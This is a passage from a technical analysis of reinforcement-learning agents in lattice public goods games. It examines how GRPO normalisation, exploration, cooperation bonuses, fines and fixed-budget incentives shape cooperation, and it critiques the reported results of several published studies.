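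The extra factor comes from the softmax step. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores only resembles the replicator equation, while natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how strongly the probabilities respond to the scores, matches it exactly. Hennes (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, makes the same correction with a one-line change that bypasses the gradient through the softmax. In tests on small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, the changed rule adapted to shifting conditions much faster than the standard policy gradient.

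### Normalisation keeps only the sign of the gap

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed in another way. An agent on the lattice has two actions, and its neighbours' choices are fixed while the simulator evaluates the candidates. The eight rewards therefore take at most two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Let q be the fraction of candidates that cooperate. Then:

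- the mean reward is the defector's reward plus q times the gap;
- the standard deviation is the absolute size of the gap times √(q(1 − q)).

A cooperating candidate beats the mean by (1 − q) times the gap. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap and leaves its sign. When cooperating pays more, the advantages are

cooperate: +√((1 − q)/q)  defect: −√(q/(1 − q))

When defecting earns a higher reward, the signs switch. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves this formula for rewards of 0 and 1. The formula also holds for any two different rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the normalised rewards unchanged. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves this invariance for policy gradients in social dilemmas.

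In the example above, cooperating gives a reward of 7.25 and defecting gives 7.2. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 increases the cooperator's reward to 20.3, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 13.1. With three cooperating candidates out of eight, the advantages are the same at both values of ρ, +1.29 for cooperators and −0.77 for defectors. With a plain policy gradient, the same increase in ρ would have made the policy move 262 times as fast.

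A larger bonus can therefore change what these agents learn only by changing where the gap is positive. Raising ρ to 10 lowers the threshold at r = 3.6 from 0.49 to 0.17, so a population at 0.3 is now above the threshold and climbs. A population at 0.6 is already above both thresholds and climbs no faster, although it ends up higher. If a stronger bonus speeds up GRPO training, the cause must lie outside this calculation, for instance in neighbourhoods where the bonus turned a negative gap positive.

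*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, since it enlarges the step when rewards vary little. Near a stable mixture, the update under a plain policy gradient shrinks as the gap approaches zero, and the population settles gently. Under GRPO, an agent's update stays at full strength until the gap changes sign and then reverses, so some oscillation is expected. Yang and colleagues saw oscillations in one run at r = 3.6, which they attribute to the bonus shrinking at high cooperation. The division could have caused or amplified them, and a run without it would help to test this.

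Normalisation removes any constant added to every reward after the bonus is applied, but the bonus formula is still sensitive to constants added beforehand, because they can change the sign of the gap.

### Where the sign-only result breaks down

With only eight candidates, all of them may be the same action, in which case their rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from them. This happens less than 1% of the time at p = 0.5, but 92% of the time at p = 0.01. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) documents the same problem in a language model. In one run with four samples per group, 69% of the groups gave no gradient. Using eight samples per group reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

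On the lattice, 40,000 agents train one network, so at p = 0.01 about 3,000 of them still supply a usable comparison in each step, and learning continues, though more weakly. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the size of the normalised gradient as √(p(1 − p)), compared with p(1 − p) for the plain gradient, so with very many samples GRPO would slow down less when p is near 0 or 1. With eight samples, most of that benefit disappears. At p = 0.01, the average update to the scores is about a quarter of what the formula predicts, and as p approaches zero it shrinks in proportion to p, as it does under the plain rule.

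Yang and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. When gradients are small but consistent, Adam enlarges the steps, which partly offsets the slowdown near the extremes. A method without GRPO's division might gain little speed from a larger bonus, because Adam cancels much of a uniform increase in the gradient.

Clipping can change the path a policy takes during training, but not its resting points. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with small enough steps, the clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the unclipped update does. In their exact calculations, clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, and every run still converged to the unclipped resting point. When they reused sampled batches eight times, the error was larger but still modest,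 at most 0.074 in total across four answer probabilities. They tested one policy on small answer spaces, so the results don't show how a grid of agents moves from one basin to another.

When agents have different neighbourhoods, the size of the gap cancels separately for each agent, and the shared network then combines their updates. The result resembles a vote, because GRPO gives agents equal weight, apart from differences in how often each tries both actions. A plain policy gradient would instead weight each agent by how much it stands to gain. At r = 3.6 and g = 0.5, with cooperators scattered at random, the average gap is 0.05, but 56% of agents gain by cooperating and 44% gain by defecting. With this random scattering, the vote changes sign at nearly the same cooperation rates as the average gap. If cooperators form large blocks, the vote and the average gap could differ in sign, since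 a majority with a little to lose would outvote a minority with a lot to gain.

The simulator's payoffs are exact, so even a gap of 0.05 between them has the right sign. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation makes little difference when rewards are free of noise, but does harm when they are noisy and close together. Measurement errors of half a unit would outweigh a gap of 0.05, and the division would turn those errors into full-sized updates.

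### Exploration can free a population or wear it down

Learning agents explore because their policies are random, and many algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy unpredictable. Garrido-Merchán matches a softmax update with such a bonus to the replicator-mutator equation from biology, in which mutation keeps reintroducing strategies that selection removes. The bonus pushes p toward one half, so it adds cooperation to a population of defectors and defection to a population of cooperators.

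How much exploration would it take to remove universal defection as a resting place? With an entropy bonus of weight w, a plain policy gradient stops moving where

payoff gap = w × ln(p/(1 − p))

At r = 3.6 and ρ = 1, a weight above about 0.93, in payoff units, eliminates the low-cooperation state, so cooperation rises from any starting point. But it settles at a rate of about 0.57 instead of 0.85, and many of the cooperators are acting at random. A designer could start with a high weight and lower it once the cooperation rate passes the threshold of 0.49, which would get most of the benefit with a temporary loss of cooperation.

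Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *MAPPO-LCR* that, in a related lattice system, entropy weights above 0.01 allowed some cooperation below r = 5, but high weights slowed the approach to full cooperation above r = 5. They call the entropy term a "mutation force".

The same paper attributes its agents' escape from an all-defector grid to the untrained network, whose first sampled actions include random cooperation. Starting from an untrained network is a much easier test than starting from a policy that has learned to defect. Training a network to defect before switching on the bonus would test whether the bonus can get agents to cooperate after they have learned to defect.

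Exploration can also destroy cooperation that depends on agents responding to each other. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. An agent that defected against a cooperator received 1 + D, and the cooperator received −D. Defecting therefore gave D more reward in any round, whatever the neighbour did. There was no population-level bonus.

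All the agents shared one deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours. A temperature setting controlled exploration, with higher temperatures making choices more random. The temperature fell during the 95,000 training steps of each run. Weng and Lee then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning, and averaged every result over 30 random seeds.

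With D = 0.25, cooperation was relatively high when the average temperature in the first half of training was 0.2 or less, and fell steadily at higher temperatures. The decline also appeared on grids of 40 by 40 and 50 by 50, and with other network sizes, optimisers and discount factors. A one-round payoff gap of −D can't sustain cooperation by itself, so the agents presumably cooperated because their neighbours' later moves depended on whether they did. Random actions make that dependence harder to learn, and the estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together as exploration increased.

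Weng and Lee blame the shared network for much of the collapse, but their evidence is mixed. Giving the network two extra inputs, the current temperature and the progress of training, made cooperation much less sensitive to exploration, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem. Splitting the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, made the trend less steep at high exploration. But the split populations cooperated much less from the start, and Weng and Lee had to define collapse for them as falling below 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the fully shared network. This is weak support for splitting the network, because the split populations had less cooperation to lose.

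One of the paper's robustness checks is also hard to interpret. It is meant to show that the learned policies themselves favour defection, by testing them with exploration switched off. But the paper describes this as setting the temperature to 1, which in its formula makes choices more random than the 0.1 used in the main evaluation.

The two studies can both be right. When cooperators and defectors simply collect their payoffs, exploration adds some cooperation to a defecting population and can push it past a threshold. But exploration also makes agents' responses less predictable, which can weaken cooperation that depends on predictable responses. The global cooperation constraint mostly resembles the first case, because its bonus depends on how many agents cooperate now rather than on how they would react to a defector.

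### How decentralised are these systems?

Each agent on the lattice chooses its own action, but the learning behind those choices depends on several things that real-world agents would have to replace or do without.

Yang and colleagues train a single policy network shared by all agents, so each update combines experience from 40,000 agents. The update still estimates what one agent would gain while its neighbours stay fixed, so sharing the network doesn't make other agents' payoffs count. This is why cooperation without the bonus begins only around r = 5. Sharing does remove variety, because agents in the same situation have the same policy and they all change together.

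Some ways of reaching cooperation require that variety. Russell and colleagues study agents who keep a partner only if both cooperated in the last round, and otherwise get a new one at random. With two-round episodes, cooperation rises on average only if b times the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities exceeds 2c, where b is the benefit from a partner's cooperation and c is the gain from defecting. At b = 3 and c = 0.1, the variance must be above 0.067. In their simulations, 1,000 separate learners started with identical policies, and with a high enough learning rate, their policies diverged by chance until a cooperative cluster formed. Agents that shared one network and received the same inputs would have zero variance. Independently owned agents would share a network only if they used the same supplier's model and sent their experience back for training.

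An agent acts once per round, but GRPO compares eight candidates, so the simulator has to supply the reward for at least one action the agent didn't take. Zheng and colleagues object to imitation models because these models require agents to know their neighbours' payoffs, which are often private. GRPO on the lattice instead requires payoffs that never occurred. An agent could calculate them if it knew r, ρ and g and could see how many others contributed to each of its pools, but few real settings have a payoff formula this simple and well known.

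Trying the two actions in different rounds is a poor substitute, because the neighbours may change in between. At r = 3.6, switching to cooperation lowers an agent's reward by 1.4 before the bonus. If one neighbour also starts cooperating, the agent gains 1.44 from the two pools they share. The agent's reward would then rise after it began to cooperate, but only because the neighbour did too. Averaging over many rounds would help, as long as the neighbours' changes don't coincide with the agent's own.

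Comparing the agents in a pool with one another would be worse. Gao and colleagues show that when a sample's reward depends on the others in its group, subtracting the group's mean reward trains the policy to produce samples that outscore the rest. For example, five agents might share a policy and a pool, and be treated as a GRPO group. An agent that contributes gives up 1, and all five agents receive r/5. Because they all receive the same benefit, contributing lowers an agent's reward by 1 relative to each of the others, whatever the value of r. The agents would learn to defect even at r = 6, where a contributor gets back 1.2 for the 1 it gives up.

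Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each sample with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. In this example the credit is r − 1, which favours cooperation when r is above 1. In their tests on a 9-billion-parameter language model, all 12 runs for which they had an exact prediction came within 0.018 of it, so the theory matches real training well, at least for language models. Team-GRPO needs no population-level signal, but it does require a way to measure what each agent adds to everyone else's reward.

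The bonus depends on g, the fraction of agents that cooperate, which the simulator calculates from all 40,000 actions. This full count is probably the easiest part to replace. A random poll of 1,000 agents would usually estimate g to within 0.03. At g = 0.5, an error of that size changes g(1 − g) by less than 0.001, so the bonus barely changes. Delays and false reports would be a bigger problem than sampling error.

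GRPO uses the average reward of its eight samples as a baseline. Other methods train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. In *MAPPO-LCR*, the critic receives the actions of the entire lattice, but only during training. But the "local" input to each agent's policy includes the global cooperation rate, so someone would have to keep broadcasting that rate after training.

If the agents in a deployed system stop learning, they don't need the critic or the payoffs of actions they didn't take. The bonus also has no effect on them, because it exists only in the training reward, and a fixed policy responds to the state of the population only through what it observes. If the agents keep learning, they need the bonus for as long as r is below 5, along with a count of cooperators and some way to tell what the other action would have earned.

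## What the lattice experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested the global cooperation constraint on their 200 by 200 lattice, with 1,000 training iterations per run, ρ = 1 and r between 3 and 6. GRPO-GCC is their name for GRPO with the bonus. They compared it with plain GRPO, Q-learning and the Fermi rule, all run on the game's ordinary payoffs. In Q-learning, each agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Under the Fermi rule, an agent is more likely to copy a neighbour the more that neighbour out-earns it.

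Most experiments started with defectors in the upper half of the grid and cooperators in the lower half. At r = 4.0, GRPO-GCC passed 90% cooperation within 100 iterations. Plain GRPO fell to nearly zero, Q-learning settled at about 41%, and the Fermi rule ended just under 60%. When Yang and colleagues varied r, cooperation under GRPO-GCC took hold at 3.6 and reached 100% at 5.

### Agreement with the calculated stable states

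These figures are very close to what the payoff gap predicts. The calculated stable states are 85% at r = 3.6, 92% at r = 4.0 and 98% at r = 4.6. The runs Yang and colleagues describe settled at about 85%, a little over 90% and about 98%.

The calculation also matches the point at which cooperation begins. A population that starts with half its members cooperating should need an r of at least 3.57, and Yang and colleagues, who raised r in steps of 0.1, saw cooperation begin at 3.6. At r = 3.5, a state with 81% cooperation exists, but a population that starts at one half can't reach it, and all 50 of their runs ended with no cooperation. With ρ = 10, they found over 95% cooperation at nearly every r they tried. The calculated level at the lowest of these, r = 3, is 98%.

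A calculation that ignores the grid works here because training mixes up the actions on the grid almost at once. Each agent's next action comes from the shared policy network, so the half-and-half pattern began to break up in the first iteration.

The grid did matter at r = 3.6 when the run began with a random mixture or all defectors. Defectors then formed clusters, which Yang and colleagues call unusual for reinforcement learning. The bonus can explain this. At a cooperation rate of 0.85, an agent gains by cooperating if cooperators hold more than 17 of the 20 other places in its groups, and gains by defecting if they hold fewer. A lone defector therefore has a reason to switch, while one surrounded by other defectors has a reason to keep defecting. At r = 4.6, one more cooperating neighbour has much less effect on the difference in reward between cooperating and defecting, and the few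 remaining defectors were scattered.

The Q-learning baseline is weak, so beating it is little evidence for the bonus. It reached about 30% cooperation at r = 3 and never passed 60%, even at r = 6, where an agent earns 1 more by cooperating whatever its neighbours do. Agents that had learned the game would nearly always cooperate at that value. Results for Q-learning also differ between implementations. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) found that cooperation on a lattice starts at an r of about 3.29, whereas Yang and colleagues' Q-learners were already cooperating at 3.0.

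### Results across fifty runs

Yang and colleagues also trained GRPO-GCC and plain GRPO 50 times at each value of r and published 95% confidence intervals for the average final cooperation rate. These intervals contradict the paper's text. According to the text, cooperation is over 80% from r = 3.6 upward, but the interval at 3.6 is 5% to 22%. Yang and colleagues also describe a run above 90% at r = 4.0, where the interval is 41% to 67%.

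Both could be right if the runs split between the two stable states. Suppose each run ends either at zero or at the calculated cooperative state, and choose the number of successful runs that best fits each published interval:

| r | Published interval | Cooperative state | Successful runs out of 50 | Interval from that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.05–0.22 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.05–0.22 |
| 3.8 | 0.18–0.42 | 0.89 | 17 | 0.18–0.42 |
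| 4.0 | 0.41–0.67 | 0.92 | 29 | 0.41–0.66 |
| 4.2 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.94 | 44 | 0.74–0.92 |

The fit is unlikely to be luck. Choosing the number of successful runs sets the middle of each interval, but the resulting split also determines the width, which is nearly right each time. If all the runs had ended near the average, the intervals would be far narrower. There is also no stable state near 0.14 or 0.54 where the runs could have ended.

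On this reading, successful runs reach 85% cooperation at r = 3.6, and about five runs in six fail. The average output at that value would be about 1.8 per agent, out of a possible 13. But Yang and colleagues report that mean cooperation across the 50 runs is above 0.85 with little variation once r passes 4.0, and that the distributions are concentrated and symmetric. Results split between 0 and 0.92 would be neither concentrated nor symmetric. The raw results of the 50 runs would show whether this reading is correct.

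The sweep over r would also be unlikely to show cooperation at every value from 3.6 upward. If Yang and colleagues used one fresh run at each value, the chance of this would be about 1 in 400, given the success rates implied by the intervals. If every run started from the same random seed, and so from the same untrained network, the chance would be closer to 1 in 6, because a network that starts above the threshold at r = 3.6 also starts above it at every higher r.

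Runs with identical settings may end differently because each starts from a different random network. All 40,000 agents share that network, so its initial bias doesn't average out the way the luck of individual choices does. One untrained network might cooperate 40% of the time and another 60%, and at r = 3.6 the threshold of 0.49 lies between them. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Untrained networks have no obvious reason to favour defection, so about half of them should start above 0.49, yet only 8 runs in 50 appear to have succeeded. To fit the intervals, the starting rates would have to centre on about 0.36. Something early in training may reduce cooperation before the bonus can take effect.

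The table's intervals for plain GRPO are also wrong or mislabeled in some way, because from r = 4.4 to 5.3 they are too wide to come from 50 runs. A cooperation rate lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, and a 95% interval from 50 runs can extend at most about 0.14 on either side of the average. The interval at r = 4.8 is 0.15 to 0.77, which extends 0.31 on either side. These intervals may come from fewer runs or a different calculation, or they may be mistakes. The one at r = 4.8 also conflicts with the text, where plain GRPO never cooperates below r = 5, as a payoff gap of r − 5 predicts. The text is more credible on this point, because the same group's other studies also found no cooperation below r = 5 with similar algorithms and no bonus.

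### Starting from universal defection

GRPO-GCC reportedly recovers from a grid of only defectors. At r = 4.6, cooperation rose from zero to about 98% within 50 iterations, and at r = 3.6 it became dominant after several dozen. Universal defection is nonetheless a stable state of the altered game at both values of r.

The likely explanation is that the untrained network probably cooperates about half the time, whatever the grid looks like. The published algorithm initialises the policy and the grid separately, and no step makes them match. After one iteration, the cooperation rate would be near one half, which is well above the threshold of 0.17 at r = 4.6 but very close to the threshold at r = 3.6. This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues don't report the cooperation rate after the first iteration. The released code could confirm it.

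Three other studies from the same group support it. All use the same lattice, with variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives.

- In Yang and colleagues' experiments with TUC-PPO, a grid of defectors at r = 3.0 first rose to about 50% cooperation and then declined to zero. Cooperation didn't pay there, so the bonus can't explain the rise.
- Yang and colleagues saw the same thing with LMFPPO-UBP at r = 4.0, where cooperation jumped to about 55% and collapsed within 100 iterations.
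- Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PPO-ACT*, trained a network for 1,000 iterations at r = 5.0, then reset the grid to half defectors and lowered r to 4.0. Cooperation was at 96.3% one iteration later and at 100% after two. The network had learned to cooperate, and the new grid made almost no difference.

The population's state is therefore stored in the network, so wiping the grid doesn't change it. To test whether the population can escape defection, an experimenter could train the network at r = 3.6 with ρ = 0 until cooperation is below 1%, and then set ρ to 1 without resetting the network. Given the payoff gap, cooperation should stay near zero.

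### Missing comparisons

The comparison between GRPO-GCC and plain GRPO is fair because only the reward differs, but it shows only that a bonus for cooperators increases cooperation. The comparisons with Q-learning and the Fermi rule change both the algorithm and the reward, so they can't show which one caused the difference. Giving all the methods the same bonus would separate the two effects.

More importantly, Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the bonus has to follow the cooperation rate. A simple control would be to raise every cooperator's payoff by a constant 25%, which is the most that their rule ever pays at ρ = 1. The gap would then be:

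r − 5 + 0.25[r(1 + 4g) − 5]

At g = 0.5 this equals the gap under the global cooperation constraint, so a population starting at one half would begin to cooperate at the same r of 3.57. At r = 3.6 the threshold would also be the same, 0.49. Above that threshold the gap keeps growing, so the population should reach universal cooperation instead of stopping at 0.85. If an experiment confirmed this, the population-level signal would contribute nothing useful to the main result, and its taper at high cooperation would lower the final level of cooperation.

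The other obvious control is a flat bonus for cooperating. At r = 3.6, GRPO-GCC gives each cooperator a bonus of 1.4 once the population settles, so a flat bonus of 1.5 would be close in size. It should produce full cooperation from any starting point, including a network that has learned to defect.

Yang and colleagues also judge success by the cooperation rate, not by what the agents earn. They publish maps of payoffs and read the low payoffs around defectors as a sign that cooperation has won. But a defector inside a cluster of defectors earns little because its neighbours contribute little. If it alone began to cooperate at r = 3.6, its payoff before the bonus would fall by 1.4. The average payoff without the bonus, across all 50 runs, would be a better measure.

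### A local reward that acts as a flat bonus

The same group has also changed the reward in other ways, which come close to supplying some of the missing controls. In a study of the MAPPO-LCR algorithm, Yang and colleagues gave every agent, including defectors, an extra reward for nearby cooperation. This reward was the number of cooperators among the agent and its four neighbours, divided by 4 and multiplied by a weight ζ, which they set to 3.

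That sounds like a reward for living among cooperators, but an agent can't change what its neighbours are doing now. Their part of the count is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects, so it drops out of the payoff gap. The agent's own choice adds 1 to the count if it cooperates. Cooperating therefore brings an extra ζ/4, or 0.75, and the gap is

r − 5 + 0.75

With this flat bonus, the gap is negative at every cooperation rate when r is below 4.25 and positive at every rate when r is above 4.25, so the population should end at either full cooperation or none.

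All 50 runs at r = 4.3 ended in universal defection, and all 50 at r = 4.4 ended in universal cooperation. The calculation puts the switch slightly too low, since it already gives cooperation an advantage of 0.05 at r = 4.3. The algorithm learns from estimated long-run rewards, not from an exact comparison of the two actions, so it might miss such a small advantage, but that doesn't explain why every run at r = 4.3 ended in defection.

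The runs showed no sign of the split between success and failure that GRPO-GCC's intervals suggest. This is to be expected, because a flat bonus creates no threshold cooperation rate, so how often the untrained network happens to cooperate matters little. The starting grid didn't affect the outcome either. At r = 4.7, cooperation became universal in under 90 iterations from all three starting patterns, and at r = 4.1 all three ended in defection.

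The recovery from a grid of defectors at r = 4.7 is more believable here than under GRPO-GCC, because the payoffs favour cooperation by 0.45 even when nobody else cooperates. The untrained network's random actions would speed up the recovery, but occasional exploration should be enough to produce it.

The study also shows that observing a population-level signal isn't enough to produce cooperation. Agents in plain MAPPO observe the cooperation rate of the whole grid but don't receive the extra reward, and every run with r below 5 ended in universal defection. At r = 5, where both actions have the same payoff, average cooperation was 42.5%.

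### A fine that grows with cooperation

LMFPPO-UBP fines defectors instead of rewarding cooperators. At half a unit for each of up to four cooperating neighbours, Yang and colleagues' fine averages 2g, so the gap in a mixed population is

r − 5 + 2g

The fine is zero when nobody cooperates, so universal defection stays stable for every r below 5. But the fine is largest when everybody else cooperates, so universal cooperation is stable for every r above 3. The global cooperation constraint has the first property but lacks the second.

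The published intervals across 50 runs are consistent with each run ending in either full cooperation or none. They imply that full cooperation was reached in 1 of the 50 runs at r = 4.0, 12 at 4.1, 29 at 4.2 and 47 at 4.3. Every run reached it at 4.4 and above. The calculated threshold falls from 0.50 at r = 4.0 to 0.35 at r = 4.3, so more networks would start above it as r rises. As with GRPO-GCC, somewhat fewer runs reached full cooperation than would be expected if the networks started near 0.5.

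Yang and colleagues varied the fine per cooperating neighbour and found that the r needed for cooperation fell from 4.9 with a fine of 0.1 to 3.6 with a fine of 0.9. With a fine of 1.1, the population cooperated fully at r = 3.0, collapsed at r = 3.1 and recovered at higher values, which puzzled them. Two stable states also offer a simple explanation for this result. The threshold is 0.45 at r = 3.0 and 0.43 at r = 3.1, so small differences between runs could decide the outcome at either value. Yang and colleagues concluded instead that excessive punishment distorts the payoffs. Repeating both settings 50 times would show whether the two values of r really produce different outcomes or the runs differed by chance.

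Their account of how cooperation spreads is also doubtful. They argue that defectors on the border of a cooperative region face the heaviest fines because cooperators surround them. The heaviest fine, 2 units, falls on a lone defector among cooperators. On the straight border of the half-and-half grid, a defector has only one cooperating neighbour out of four, so its fine is 0.5. At r = 4.5, where cooperation spread across the whole grid within 30 iterations, this fine exactly cancels the advantage of defecting, so the agent has no reason to switch. Cooperation probably spread because the shared network mixed the two regions, after which the average defector had about two cooperating neighbours.

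### A constraint that may not reach the policy

TUC-PPO is the most elaborate of the group's methods, since it uses one measure, "team utility", both in its constraint and in each agent's reward. A cooperator's team utility is what it earns from the pool centred on itself, and a defector's is zero. Because the measure excludes what defectors gain from the pool, it acts as another private reward for cooperating, although Yang and colleagues present it as a measure of collective welfare.

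The constraint's penalty in the training loss is a multiplier times the shortfall in team utility, averaged over the actions the agents took. A term in the loss can change the policy only if it varies with the network's weights. Once the agents have acted, their team utility is a fixed number, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is zero. Including the multiplier in the reward could avoid this problem, because the multiplier would then affect which actions the algorithm reinforces. In the published equations, the rewards used for reinforcement contain the blend of individual and team payoffs but not the multiplier.

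As written, then, the penalty has no effect on what the agents learn. There are two more reasons to doubt that it matters:

- The rule for updating the multiplier increases it by an amount proportional to its current value. If it starts at zero, it stays there.
- At r = 3.5, average team utility reaches the required 0.5 once about 48% of the population cooperates. Even a working constraint would be satisfied at that point, so it couldn't drive cooperation from one half to 100%.

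The code may differ from the equations. A run with the blended reward but without the penalty would settle the question. Yang and colleagues instead compared the full method with plain PPO, Q-learning and the Fermi rule, none of which used the blended reward.

The blended reward can account for the two outcomes they saw. Its weight on team utility starts at about one half and changes little. With equal weights, the payoff gap is half the ordinary gap plus half a cooperator's team utility:

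½(r − 5) + ½[r(1 + 4g)/5 − 1]

At r = 3.5 this rises from −0.9 when nobody cooperates to +0.5 when everybody does. Both extremes are stable, and every run of TUC-PPO ended at 0% or 100% cooperation.

The calculation is less accurate about where the switch occurs. For r = 3.5, it puts the threshold at about 0.6, so most runs starting near one half should have failed. But the published interval of 0.76 to 0.96 corresponds to 43 successes in 50 runs. The agents did better here than expected from the one-round payoffs, but worse than expected under the fine.

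TUC-PPO has the same mismatch between single and repeated runs. The paper reports universal cooperation from r = 3.3 upward and features a run at that value that reached it within 20 iterations. But the interval across repeated runs at r = 3.3 is 0.03 to 0.21, which is what 6 successes in 50 would give. Yang and colleagues state that individual runs of TUC-PPO end at one extreme or the other, which supports reading GRPO-GCC's low averages as a mix of runs at opposite extremes too.

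### Local and global signals

The four rules differ in which extremes they make stable. The last column gives the steps of r between which successful runs became the majority. Except for MAPPO-LCR, where all the runs agreed, these values rely on success counts inferred from the published intervals.

| Rule | Universal defection is stable | Universal cooperation is stable | Most runs cooperate from |
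|---|---|---|---|
| Global cooperation constraint, ρ = 1 | below r = 5 | from r = 5 | 3.9–4.0 |
| MAPPO-LCR, ζ = 3 | below r = 4.25 | above r = 4.25 | 4.3–4.4 |
| LMFPPO-UBP, fine of 0.5 | below r = 5 | above r = 3 | 4.1–4.2 |
| TUC-PPO, equal weights | below r = 5 | above r = 3 | 3.3–3.4 |

The last column can't be used to rank the designs, because their bonuses and fines differ in size. Doubling ζ, for example, would move MAPPO-LCR's switch from 4.25 to 3.5. The two middle columns are more informative. Only the flat bonus makes universal defection unstable below r = 5, and it uses no information about the population. The global cooperation constraint is the only rule that leaves universal cooperation unstable throughout that range.

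None of these results shows that a global signal works better or worse than a local one, because no study tested the same rule in both forms. LMFPPO-UBP would allow an easy comparison: replace each defector's count of cooperating neighbours with four times the global cooperation rate. The average fine would still be 2g. As long as training keeps the grid well mixed, the two versions should give nearly the same results. They would differ if cooperators formed large blocks, because the global version would also fine defectors far from any cooperator.

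### Whether cooperation would survive a disturbance

All of these studies show where a population ends up, but not whether it would return there after a disturbance. This matters because cooperation can last a long time without being stable. After Yang and colleagues lowered r to 4.0 in *PPO-ACT*, the population stayed at 100% cooperation for the rest of the run, even though there was no bonus and any agent could have earned 1 more by defecting. When they lowered r to 3.0 instead, cooperation also reached 100%, stayed there for four iterations, and then collapsed completely by iteration 27.

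Cooperation probably survived so long at r = 4.0 because the network had almost stopped choosing to defect. Agents that never defect can't learn that defecting yields a higher payoff. A long stretch of full cooperation in MAPPO-LCR or TUC-PPO could persist for the same reason, so it adds little evidence beyond the payoff gap. GRPO-GCC's settled level of cooperation at r = 3.6 is better evidence, since about 15% of the agents were still defecting and the network could keep comparing the two actions.

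Yang and colleagues claim that TUC-PPO is more stable against invasion by defectors, but they vary only the starting grid and never introduce defectors into a population that has settled. A test of this claim would have to change the network itself, for instance by training it briefly with the bonus switched off, because a cooperative network would restore cooperation at the next iteration if some agents on the grid were merely switched to defection. At r = 4.0, cooperation under GRPO-GCC should recover if the bonus returns while cooperation is still above 0.34, and keep falling to universal defection if the bonus returns later.

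## Rewards and penalties tied to the number of cooperators

The bonuses and fines in the lattice experiments existed only in training, so nobody had to fund them. When an institution pays agents from a real budget, each agent's share depends on how many others qualify. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012) study an institution that has a fixed sum for each group. The institution either shares that sum equally among the group's cooperators or uses it to fine the group's defectors, each by the same amount.

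### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose each group of five on the lattice has a budget of B units a round. There is one group for each agent, so the institution spends at most B per agent. An agent that is the only cooperator in its five groups collects all five budgets, or 5B. When everyone cooperates, each agent gets a fifth of the budget from each of its five groups, or B in total.

Between those extremes, the average reward follows from dividing the total payout by the number of cooperators. In a well-mixed population, a group contains at least one cooperator with probability 1 − (1 − g)⁵, so the average payout per group is B times that. There are as many groups as agents, and a fraction g of the agents cooperate, so a cooperator receives B[1 − (1 − g)⁵]/g on average. Swapping cooperators and defectors gives the average fine. The payoff gaps are:

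rewards: r − 5 + B[1 − (1 − g)⁵]/g

penalties: r − 5 + B(1 − g⁵)/(1 − g)

*The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013) derives these incentive terms for groups of any size. As cooperation rises, the reward always shrinks because more agents share the budget, and the fine always grows because the institution concentrates it on fewer defectors.

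When r = 3.6 and B = 0.5, a lone cooperator receives a reward of 2.5, more than the 1.4 it loses by contributing, so cooperation spreads. The reward falls to 1.4 at g = 0.295, and the population settles there whether g starts above or below that value. With penalties, a defector among defectors is fined only 0.5, while a lone defector among cooperators is fined 2.5, so universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable. The threshold between these two outcomes is g = 0.705, which is 1 − 0.295.

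The same contrast appears for any budget between 0.28 and 1.4. Below 0.28, neither kind of incentive stops the population from moving to defection, and above 1.4, either one produces full cooperation from any starting point.

A fixed-budget reward gives each cooperator a smaller bonus as more agents cooperate. With B = 1.19, cooperation settles at 85%, the same level as under the global cooperation constraint at ρ = 1, but the fixed budget reaches that level from universal defection. Its payout never exceeds 1.19 per agent along the way, while the constraint's payout peaks at about 1.32. Even an institution with a tight limit on spending per round would therefore do better with the fixed budget.

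This scheme needs only a count of the cooperators in each group. If the institution instead kept one budget for the whole population, each cooperator would receive B/g, which is strictly a population-level signal. In a very large population, universal defection would then be unstable however small the budget, because the first cooperator would receive all of it. With 40,000 agents and B = 0.5, that agent would receive 20,000 units for an action that costs it 1.4. But the final cooperation rate would rise only from 0.30 to 0.36. A cap on individual rewards would prevent such an extreme reward and still make universal defection unstable, as long as the cap was above 1.4.

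### Letting agents leave

A penalty budget of 0.5 is enough to maintain universal cooperation but not to establish it. Sasaki and colleagues solve this problem by letting agents opt out of the game.

In the model, an agent that stays out earns zero, while one that joins pays an entry fee. The game goes ahead if at least two agents in a sampled group choose to play. Contributions benefit only the other players, so a contributor loses its whole contribution whatever r is. In the main example, groups have up to five players, r is 3, the contribution is 1 and the fee is 0.5. Each player nets 1.5 if all contribute and loses 0.5 if none does.

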